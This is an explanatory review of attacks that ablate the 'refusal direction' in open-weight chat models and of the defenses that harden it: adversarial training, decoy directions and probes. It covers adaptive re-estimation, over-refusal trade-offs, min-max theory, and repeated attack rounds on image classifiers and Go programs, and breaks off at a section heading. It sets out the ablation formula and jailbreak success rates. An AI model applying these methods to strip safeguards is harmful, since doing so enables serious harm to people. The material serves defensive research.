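# Hardening the Internal Feature an Attack Exploited, and What Attackers Do Next

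## What defenders harden and what counts as winning the next round

Developers train chat models to refuse to help with serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems. That refusal depends on patterns of activity inside the model, and researchers have learned to find some of these patterns and switch them off. An attacker who does the same gets a model that answers much of what it used to refuse. Some defenses train the model to keep refusing without the pattern that the attack exploited, or build a safeguard that relies on that pattern. Whether this stops attackers or leads them to another method is unsettled, partly because people define a successful defense differently.

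The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and edit. A developer cannot recall a downloaded copy. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports thousands of publicly hosted variants with their refusals removed.

### Features inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, these numbers travel in the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything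 the earlier layers have written. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. An internal feature is a pattern of activity, often one such direction, that stands for a concept or drives a behavior. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts a well-known case from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature influenced the model's output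 as well as responding to mentions of the bridge.

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one vector from another. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) explains that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so the difference roughly represents gender. A probe is a small classifier that uses a direction to detect a property from the model's activations, for instance that the next stretch of text will be in French, without changing the model.

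### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied subtraction to refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The estimate is a difference in means:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, a direction of length 1. Ablation then removes from an activation x whatever part of it lies along that direction:

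x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂, and everything perpendicular to r̂ stays the same. In each of the 13 models, the researchers found one direction whose removal suppressed refusal of harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Together, these results are evidence that the direction helps cause refusal.

An attacker can also make the change permanent by writing it into the model's weights, an edit hobbyists call abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) stresses how few resources this needs compared with earlier attacks, which retrained the model on harmful examples. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes one refinement, which sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests instead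 of deleting it, because that average is not necessarily zero. In small early trials, plain deletion had noticeably damaged the model's performance.

Later work suggests that the single-direction account is too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. It therefore matters which of these two directions a monitor reads.

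In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing activations along any of them increased refusal by about the same amount and caused about as many refusals of harmless requests. Removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on most of the harmful sets, but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several kinds of request that a model declines for other reasons, such as missing information. One direction therefore doesn't fully account for refusal, but removing it is often enough for an attacker who only wants answers to harmful requests.

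### What defenders do with the feature

It may seem odd to defend a direction in activation space when most attackers type prompts. Yu and colleagues offer a reason. They took four methods of attacking by prompt, ran them on three models, and measured how each successful attack shifted the model's activations. The average shift pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction, far more closely than chance would produce. When they reset that one component to the value it had on plain harmful requests, most of the attacks' success disappeared. If attacks that look unrelated all work by lowering the same signal, then hardening the model against the loss of that signal ought to stop many of them at once. I find no fault in the reasoning as a motive for

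 these defenses, but it rests on attacks that existed before anyone had hardened anything.

Defenders use such a feature in three ways. Some train the model to work without it, by ablating the refusal direction during training while the model learns to refuse anyway. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave correctly on attacked examples. Latent adversarial training is the broader version, where the attack perturbs internal activations instead of the input. Others reroute the feature. A circuit breaker trains the model's representations of harmful output away from their original form, so that harmful generation breaks down partway. Others leave the model unchanged and monitor it with a probe that flags the feature when it appears.

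Muhamed and colleagues use a hybrid defense. It leaves the refusal machinery in place and adds a strong decoy signal on harmful requests, so that an attacker's subtraction picks up the decoy.

### Rounds and attackers

A round consists of an attack, a defense against it, and a new attack on the defended model. Who wins depends heavily on whether the new attack is fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack is prepared without knowledge of the defended model and then replayed against it. An adaptive attacker builds or re-estimates the attack on the defended model itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, also requires that the adaptive attack come after the defender has completely specified the defense. If the defender then changes something, the attacker can attack again.

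In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very little use. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Later results support them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most.

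Attackers who target refusal can adapt to a defense to varying degrees. They may reuse the direction from the original model, estimate a new one on the hardened model, or keep re-estimating as each removal exposes what is left. Muhamed and colleagues measured the effect of repeated re-estimation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before the defense, ablation succeeded on 85% of harmful requests. With the decoy in place, it succeeded on 1.8% with a single new estimate and on up to 65% with repeated re-estimation. Both attackers had access to the same defended model, so testing only a single new estimate would have made the problem look solved.

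### Closure, relocation and displacement

Closure means that adaptive attackers with the stated access and budget no longer succeed by any tested route. The definition is limited to tested routes because robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal. It requires that no attack works, but experiments can only show that particular attacks fail. The budget matters because, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*, researchers usually test defenses against harmful retraining at a fixed amount of training, but an attacker who holds the weights can train for longer.

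In relocation, the exploited function moves to another layer or direction, where the same kind of attack exploits it again. In displacement, attacks succeed through a different weakness that hardening the feature does not address.

Suppose a model has only two coordinates and refuses whenever coordinate 1 exceeds 2. Harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 0), so the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). Ablating it turns the typical harmful request from (4, 1) into (0, 1), and the model complies. The typical harmless request is unchanged, so the attacker still has a working model.

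After the defender retrains, the hardened model refuses when either coordinate exceeds 2. Harmful requests now average (4, 4), while harmless ones stay at (0, 1). If the attacker replays the old direction, the harmful average becomes (0, 4). Coordinate 2 is still above the threshold, so the model refuses and the defense wins against a fixed attack.

An adaptive attacker repeats the subtraction and gets (4, 3), which has length 5, so the new direction is (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees from the old one. The typical harmful request has a component of 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.6 along this direction. Ablation removes 5.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.48, 3.36) and leaves (−0.48, 0.64). Neither coordinate exceeds 2, so the model complies. This is relocation, because retraining moved refusal to a new direction that the same method could still find.

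The typical harmless request also ends up at (−0.48, 0.64), because the gap between the two averages is r itself. Removing everything along r therefore closes the gap, whatever the retraining did to its angle. With the correction that Yu and colleagues use, both averages land on (0, 1), where harmless requests normally sit. To survive a fresh estimate, a hardened model has to rely on something that the averages at that point do not show. Harmful requests might, for example, scatter evenly between (4, 1) and (−4, 1), with the model refusing at both extremes. Their average would then be (0, 1), the same as for harmless requests, and subtracting one from the other would give zero. But an attacker who looked at the spread instead of the average would spot coordinate 1 at once, so the defense would defeat only one way of estimating the direction. Real models also have many layers, and later ones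 can partly make up for what an edit removed earlier, which this two-coordinate example cannot show.

In displacement, an attacker rewords a harmful request so that it lands near (0, 1) from the start, with no ablation needed. Both coordinates are low, so the hardened model complies, and the work on coordinate 2 makes no difference.

Real models show signs of both. Young cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports a more concentrated encoding of refusal after training, and *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on deceptive defenses for open-weight models, cites evidence that adaptive retraining reorganizes the geometry of refusal without removing it. If a refusal signal stays compact after it moves, attackers may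 be able to find it by estimating it again, though compactness alone does not prove that an attack will succeed.

Yu and colleagues found that some prompt attacks still worked on their hardened Llama model, often by drawing it into another language or very colloquial English. Both differ considerably in style from the instructions they had used to estimate the refusal direction. Young describes another way around: a newer kind of weight edit that adjusts whole weight matrices until harmful requests produce activity resembling that of harmless ones. Because this edit doesn't estimate a refusal direction, a defense that works by spoiling that estimate may do little against it.

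Displacement does not make the defender's claim false. For Carlini and colleagues, a defense comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They consider an attack outside the threat model useful research, but not a break of the defense. All of the defenders' claims can therefore hold while the model still gives the harmful answer. People who rely on the model will care about that answer, so the results need separate entries for whether the claims held and whether the model gave the harmful answer.

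### When attack success falls for the wrong reason

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, decides the attacked model answered. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that "harmful" has no formal definition and that many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. Young cites a comparison of judges with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Searching replies for refusal phrases scored 0.37, the widely used classifier WildGuard 0.61, and language models trained specifically as judges about 0.81. A difference of a few points in attack success rate between two defenses may therefore reflect the choice of judge.

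Averaging success rates over attacks can also mislead. If one attack succeeds on half of the requests and a second attack succeeds on the other half, the average is 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every request. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the best attack against it.

Besides closure, relocation and displacement, a fourth possible outcome of a round is that attack success falls because the model refuses or garbles everything. In the two-coordinate model, the defender could lower the threshold on coordinate 1 from 2 to −1. The model would then refuse the typical harmful request even at (−0.48, 0.64), where the adaptive attack left it, and attack success would be zero. But it would also refuse the ordinary harmless request at (0, 1), which would make it useless.

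Such a failure shows up as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Joad and colleagues measure the fraction of harmless prompts refused, alongside the same fraction for harmful prompts. In a milder case than the one above, Yu and colleagues found that an older form of adversarial training cut the success rate of refusal ablation on Mistral-7B from 85.6% to 44.6%. Compliance with harmless requests that merely sound risky also fell, from 92.4% to 80.0%, so part of the gain may have come from general caution.

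Garbling needs its own test, since a model that produces nonsense has not refused anything. Muhamed and colleagues therefore report attack success together with scores for conversation and general knowledge. Garbling is especially tricky to judge with circuit breakers, because they are meant to make harmful output incoherent. Nonsense counts as damage only when it comes in reply to a harmless request, such as a question about cooking.

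## Theory: what training against one feature can guarantee

A guarantee, unlike a test, has to cover attacks nobody has tried yet. Work on such guarantees usually starts from research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes the classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a single formula:

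min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, it usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for parameters that keep the average loss low even under those worst changes. Adversarial training alternates between the two.

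If the result is close to zero, no change in S fools the model on more than a few inputs, however the attacker finds it. This guarantee is stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it covers only changes in S. A classifier trained for changes up to ε may fail at 2ε, or when someone rotates the picture.

Even inside S, the guarantee depends on how well the search finds the worst change. Mądry and colleagues searched by taking repeated steps that raise the loss, returning to S whenever a step left it. For each of five images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured that other attacks using gradients (the slope of the loss) would do no better, but accepted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The losses were also well above zero, and against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept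 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to refusal. They replace the loss with a safety score that compares how likely the model is to refuse with how likely it is to comply. S becomes a set of vectors that the attacker may add to the residual stream, such as all vectors up to a certain length. Searching that set at every training step takes a lot of compute, so they use a single candidate instead, which is to remove the refusal direction. To support this choice, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the worst case.

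That is weak evidence. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B, one of their models, has 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction (the typical cosine is about 0.016). If a second harmful direction existed, 99 random vectors would almost certainly miss it. The training therefore covers something closer to a single direction, re-estimated as the model changes, than to all vectors up to a given length.

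S is also harder to choose for model edits than for images. For images, the bound ε is justified because a person would notice a larger change. Someone who edits a downloaded model can make changes of any size, as long as the model still works afterward. A realistic S would contain every edit that leaves the model useful, and there are far too many of these to search.

### The order of play

Let A(θ, a) be the success rate of attack a on model θ. For any particular attack a₀,

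A(θ, a₀) ≤ max over a of A(θ, a)

The success rate of a fixed attack is thus a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. A high rate shows that the defense is vulnerable, but a low rate doesn't rule out that the best attacker succeeds much more often.

Suppose an attacker has two routes, each of which succeeds on 80% of requests unless the defender has hardened it, and the defender can harden only one. If the attacker chooses first, the defender hardens that route and the success rate is zero. If the defender chooses first, the attacker takes the other route and succeeds 80% of the time. Testing a defense on the past attacks it was designed around measures the first case, but a released model faces the second, because attackers can choose a route after the defense is fixed.

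Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to an edit of the weights and the attacker responds after seeing it. The attacker maximizes the success rate, minus a penalty if the model's capability falls below a threshold and a penalty for the effort the attack takes. They also define a capability-constrained success rate, the highest rate among attacks that keep capability at or above the threshold. The game suits open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall. It also allows for a defense that deters attackers without making attacks impossible. An attacker who keeps re-estimating has reason to stop once the effort and damage to the model from another round would outweigh the gain. Ablation takes little effort, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the damage.

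A developer who serves a model over the internet can retrain it after each attack, but the exchange may never settle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 in class A and −0.3 in class B, and an attacker can shift it by 0.7. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker pushes class A's average down to −0.4. Retraining on the shifted data makes the weight negative. The attacker then pushes class A's average up to +1.0, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough features of this kind and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the training never converges.

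Yet the same game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. The classifier at that equilibrium puts zero weight on every feature the attacker can flip and relies on the others. So a long run of broken defenses doesn't prove that a good one is impossible, because round-by-round training may keep failing to find it. But the equilibrium is useful only if there is an informative feature the attacker can't flip, and an attacker who can edit any activation may be able to flip them all.

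### The argument for closure

Yu and colleagues hardened refusal because unrelated attacks all seemed to lower the same internal signal. If every successful attack lowers that signal, training against the drop also covers prompts nobody has written yet. More formally, if a set T contains the internal effect of every attack, no attack can do more damage than the worst member of T.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument. Ordinary adversarial training struggles with attacks that differ from its training examples. But the model makes its predictions using compressed, abstract representations in its inner layers, and perturbing these may cause a failure even if nobody knows which input would. The researchers used latent adversarial training to remove trojans (hidden behaviors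 that a trigger activates) and to defend against classes of attack that they had left out of training.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) bounds how much higher a model's loss can be on an unforeseen attack than on the attack used in training. The bound grows with variation, which measures how far the model's features can move, on average, across the inputs that the new attack can produce. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues prove a related bound using logits, the scores that a classifier gives each class. A defender can measure either quantity once the new attack is known. Before then, the 2022 result requires assuming a function that links variation under the training attack to variation under the new one.

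For refusal, the guarantee depends on whether T contains every attack. There is evidence that several prompt attacks lower the refusal signal. This may be the only way to suppress refusal, or it may just be the easiest of several, which attackers working on an unhardened model would keep finding. Restoring the signal would disable their prompts in either case, so telling the two explanations apart requires attacks developed against a model where lowering the signal no longer works.

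### The argument for displacement

If attackers can get a harmful answer by exploiting any of several features, hardening the one behind the best attack only lowers their success rate to that of the next best attack. For example, if attacks on three features succeed on 85%, 60% and 30% of requests, hardening the first feature leaves an attack that succeeds on 60%, and hardening the first two leaves one that succeeds on 30%.

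How bad this is depends on how the model combines its signals. If any one of three signals is enough to trigger a refusal, the attacker has to suppress all three. If refusal works as a chain, in which the model recognizes harm, decides to refuse and then writes the refusal, the attacker only has to disrupt one step. A chain would also explain why different attacks appear to share a feature. Disguising a request stops the model from recognizing the harm, so the refusal signal falls. Training the model to refuse without that signal may push it to rely on its earlier recognition of harm, which the disguise prevents.

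The arguments lead to different predictions about a hardened model. Under closure, many kinds of attack should lose most of their success together, including kinds absent from training, and success should stay low as attackers spend more time. Under displacement, the attack used in training should lose the most success, and the attacks that still work should change the model's activations in other ways. Under relocation, re-estimating the feature by the same method would restore most of the attack's success.

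### Trade-offs between kinds of attack

Displacement as described so far leaves the other attack routes unchanged, but hardening can also make a model more vulnerable to them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple setting, robustness to one kind of input change implies vulnerability to another.

In their setting, a classifier tells two classes apart using one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. The weak features, say 10,000 of them, are very noisy, and each averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04, and another can change the features by a total of 2, distributed in any way.

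A classifier that uses only the strong feature works against an attacker who spreads the change, since +1 only drops to 0.96, but fails against one who concentrates the change and turns +1 into −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. Their sum averages 200, so a concentrated change of 2 hardly matters, but 10,000 shifts of 0.04 subtract 400 and lower the average to −200. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier, including one that combines both kinds of feature, has an error rate of at least one half averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

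They stress that real data are much more complicated, and the trade-off they measured on photographs was far milder. On CIFAR10, a model trained only against spread-out changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose the worse of the two kinds of change for each image. Training against both kinds raised that 16.4% to 61.1%, compared with the 66.2% possible without any trade-off. Most of the loss therefore came from leaving one kind out of training, and only about five points came from a conflict between the two.

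Adding attacks to the training set also has limits. A model trained against both spread-out changes and small rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both, which the training had not covered.

Later work has extended these results without settling how severe the trade-off has to be. Dai and colleagues found that simply fine-tuning a classifier on each new attack makes it less robust to earlier ones. Penalizing large changes in the logits reduced the problem across more than 100 combinations of attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), changing the emphasis on pixel-level attacks during training shifted robustness between them and 18 semantic attacks, but left overall robust accuracy about the same. The paper lists a theory of such trade-offs as future work.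 A review of language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that a model hardened against word substitutions can remain vulnerable to paraphrases, and that defending against one class of attack sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others.

*MixAT* (2025) measured something similar on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The suffix attack in the table appends an optimized string of tokens to the request, and the paraphrase attack rewords the request persuasively. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one tested attack succeeded. The last column shows how often the model complied with harmless requests that sound risky, so higher is better.

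| Training against | Suffix attack | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on either attack alone nearly eliminated that attack but left 77.5% of requests open to some other one. Perturbing the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) around each paraphrase protected against many more attacks, though the model then refused more harmless requests. The success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 test requests, but the gaps are large enough to be meaningful even with so small a sample. Two versions of latent adversarial training on the same model left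 97.5% and 52.5% of requests open to at least one attack, well short of the broad coverage that Casper and colleagues hope for. A version for Llama-3-8B left 40% open, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

Tramèr and Boneh also found a subtler failure. They trained a model on handwritten digits against three kinds of change at once, and it seemed to resist gradient-based attacks. But its accuracy was only about 50% once they added attacks that don't use gradients. The model had learned to flatten the gradients that the training attack followed, which hid its weakness from that kind of attack without removing it.

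### How much a decoy can hide

The decoy defense of Muhamed and colleagues deliberately disrupts the attacker's search. A few edited neurons read the refusal signal and add a large decoy signal at right angles to it.

To analyze how well this hides refusal, Muhamed and colleagues consider an attacker who collects differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests as the columns of a matrix C. The attacker ablates the k strongest directions in C. The ordinary difference in means is the case of one column and k = 1. A direction's strength is its singular value, written σ, and σₖ(C) is the strength of the weakest direction that the attacker selects. The refusal subspace contains all the directions that cause refusal. Its overlap with the ablated directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they share a direction. The general bound is:

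overlap ≤ (size of the refusal part of C) / σₖ(C)

A strong direction in C can therefore contain little refusal if the refusal part of C is small. For the decoy defense, they split C into the decoy signal and a remainder of size ρ, of which the refusal part has size ρᵣ. If the decoys are at right angles to the whole refusal subspace, and the k-th strongest decoy direction has a strength σₖ greater than ρ, then:

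overlap ≤ ρᵣ / (σₖ − ρ)

Stronger decoys give a tighter bound, but strength is limited. Suppose the squared strengths of the decoy directions may add up to at most B². The best way to protect against an attacker who removes k directions is to divide this energy equally among k decoys, which leaves each with a strength of B/√k. With B = 10, ρ = 1 and ρᵣ = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Directions removed (k) | Strength of each decoy | Bound on overlap |
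|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 / 9 ≈ 0.06 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 / 4 ≈ 0.13 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33 |

Starting at k = 45, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. At k = 100, the decoys are no stronger than the remainder, and the theorem no longer applies.

This is harder for the defender because they must divide the energy before the attacker chooses k. Against an attacker who removes a single direction, sixteen decoys of strength 2.5 give a bound of 0.33, while one concentrated decoy gives 0.06 but no bound against an attacker who removes two. In tests on Llama-3-8B, going from one decoy per layer to four likewise weakened protection against single-direction attacks and strengthened it against 16-direction ones.

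The theorem also assumes that the decoys are at right angles to everything that causes refusal. The defense enforces this for only one estimated direction per layer. If refusal depends on several directions, a decoy may overlap with one that the defender didn't estimate.

Even when the overlap is small, ablation can also remove the entire average refusal signal at a given point in the model. In the k = 1 example, suppose the decoy is at right angles to the remainder. The contrast then has length √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05, and its overlap with refusal is 0.5 / 10.05 ≈ 0.05, within the bound. But ablation removes everything along the contrast, and 10.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5, which is the entire average refusal signal at that point. The ablated direction is tilted only slightly toward refusal, but the decoy makes the amount removed along it very large. As in the two-coordinate example, refusal can then survive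 only through later layers or something that the averages do not show. To relate overlap to behavior, Muhamed and colleagues assume that compliance rises by at most a constant multiple of the overlap, which they acknowledge is a modeling assumption.

Finally, the bound holds only for one matrix C, measured before any ablation. An attacker who removes the strongest direction and measures again gets a new matrix. With a single decoy, the decoy's strength drops from 10 to around zero, so it no longer exceeds the remainder, as the bound requires. Spreading the energy over more decoys means the attacker has more directions to remove, but the bound still doesn't carry over from one round to the next. The decoy neurons respond roughly to the square of the refusal signal they read, so an ablation that changes this signal also changes the remaining decoys.

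Muhamed and colleagues therefore count the decoys strong enough to keep the overlap below a chosen level, and use this count only as a guide to how many rounds a defense might last. In the example, keeping the overlap below 0.25 requires decoys stronger than 1 + 0.5/0.25 = 3, and a budget of 10 allows eleven of them. The theorems do not limit an attacker who keeps re-estimating, which is consistent with how far repeated re-estimation raised attack success on Llama-3-8B.

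## Repeated-round experiments with image classifiers and Go programs

To tell whether a repair stops attacks or only shifts them to another weakness, researchers have to keep attacking the same kind of system after each repair. They have done this over many rounds in image classification and the board game Go.

Researchers harden image classifiers by training them on images with altered pixels, and Go programs by training them on board positions where they went wrong. Neither method targets a specific internal feature, so the network changes internally in whatever way reduces its errors. These experiments can show whether a hardened system keeps failing, how it fails and how much effort the next attack takes. They can't show whether a feature moved to a different layer or direction, which is the kind of relocation that matters for refusal, because nobody identified a feature to compare before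 and after training. The attackers are also weaker than someone who downloads a language model, since they choose pixels or moves and never edit the network. Repeated rounds have recently been tried on language models too. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attackers and defenders trained against each other and resistance to prompt injections rose almost steadily, but that training also works through inputs and doesn't target a chosen internal feature.

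### Image classifiers since 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses that a leading conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker's search. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two defenses whose claims held both used adversarial training.

Researchers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 of the published defenses they examined, even though each had passed adaptive tests by its own designers. They had to tailor each attack to the defense because no single strategy would have worked on all of them. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on the effort put into it, and designers are badly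 placed to find new attacks after blocking every one they could think of.

A year later, *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) used the networks' internal features to attack them. Earlier attacks had mostly treated a classifier as one function from pixels to labels. Yu, Gao and Xu attached a small extra classifier to each block of layers in a defended network and trained it on the usual labels, leaving the network itself unchanged. They then searched for a pixel change that raised a weighted mix of two losses, one from the network's final output and one from an intermediate classifier. If the intermediate classifier was already wrong, the search used only the output loss. They tested the altered image on the original network. Every change stayed within the usual limit per pixel, so the attack was one that the defenses claimed to cover.

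They ran this on 20 published defenses for CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs. Thirteen lost at most nine points from their published accuracy under attack, and the other seven lost between 24 and 77 points. The table shows five of the 20. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that does not use intermediate layers.

| Defense | Accuracy, no attack | Published accuracy under attack | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
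|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with perturbed weights | 88.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.0% | 53.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 93.3% | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Manifold regularization | 90.8% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Several of the defenses that collapsed also trained on attacked images, but they didn't choose those images by searching for the highest loss. The most relevant of these defenses, feature scattering, chooses images that push the network's internal features as far as possible from their normal values. Its accuracy under a good attack was well below that of standard adversarial training.

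The internal features contributed less to these breaks than the paper's title suggests, since AutoAttack had already brought all seven weak defenses to within 2.5 points of the LAFEAT result. The defenses' accuracy fell far below the reported figures mostly because the original papers used weak tests. The main benefit of using intermediate layers was speed.

Yu, Gao and Xu also tried the corresponding defense, which is the closest this literature comes to hardening an internal feature. They gave two identical networks ordinary adversarial training, but in one they also trained the intermediate classifiers on the attacked images. Under the attack that uses intermediate layers, accuracy was 41.05% for the ordinary network and 41.26% for the hardened one. Under the version that doesn't use them, it was 41.21% and 41.50%. They conclude that hardening these features improves robustness, but with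 one network in each condition, a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily be chance. The defense also had very little to fix, because using the intermediate layers had made the attack on the ordinary network only 0.16 points stronger.

Adversarial training has provided the protection claimed for it, but those claims were limited. The best defense in the 2021 comparison still misclassified about 40% of attacked images, even though the attacks stayed within the set of changes it had trained on. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) still lists image classifiers among the systems that "fail catastrophically when presented with adversarial inputs".

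### The cyclic weakness in Go

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, while image classifiers and language models had struggled to surpass people. An attacker can only make legal moves. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a program doesn't have to give up ordinary performance to become robust, though an image classifier may have to. The researchers also knew exactly which weakness they wanted to remove.

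In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move.

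*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. The first one got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the formal scoring rules still favored the attacker. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own territory. The patched program lost none of 1,000 games to the old attack. A new adversary then exploited a different weakness and won 95.7% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

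To exploit this second weakness, the adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones, and then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would almost every time. The adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched 2022 network at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, but it otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

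The rule about passing worked because passing is a single move that a programmer can forbid. No comparable rule covers rings, which vary in size and interior shape, can sit anywhere on the board, and are often worth building. Defenders therefore had to rely on training.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against the same kind of adaptive attack. The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of the defended program and learns only from its own moves. While searching, it can query the defended network for its move in any position, but it has no access to the network's weights or gradients.

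### Training on positions from earlier attacks

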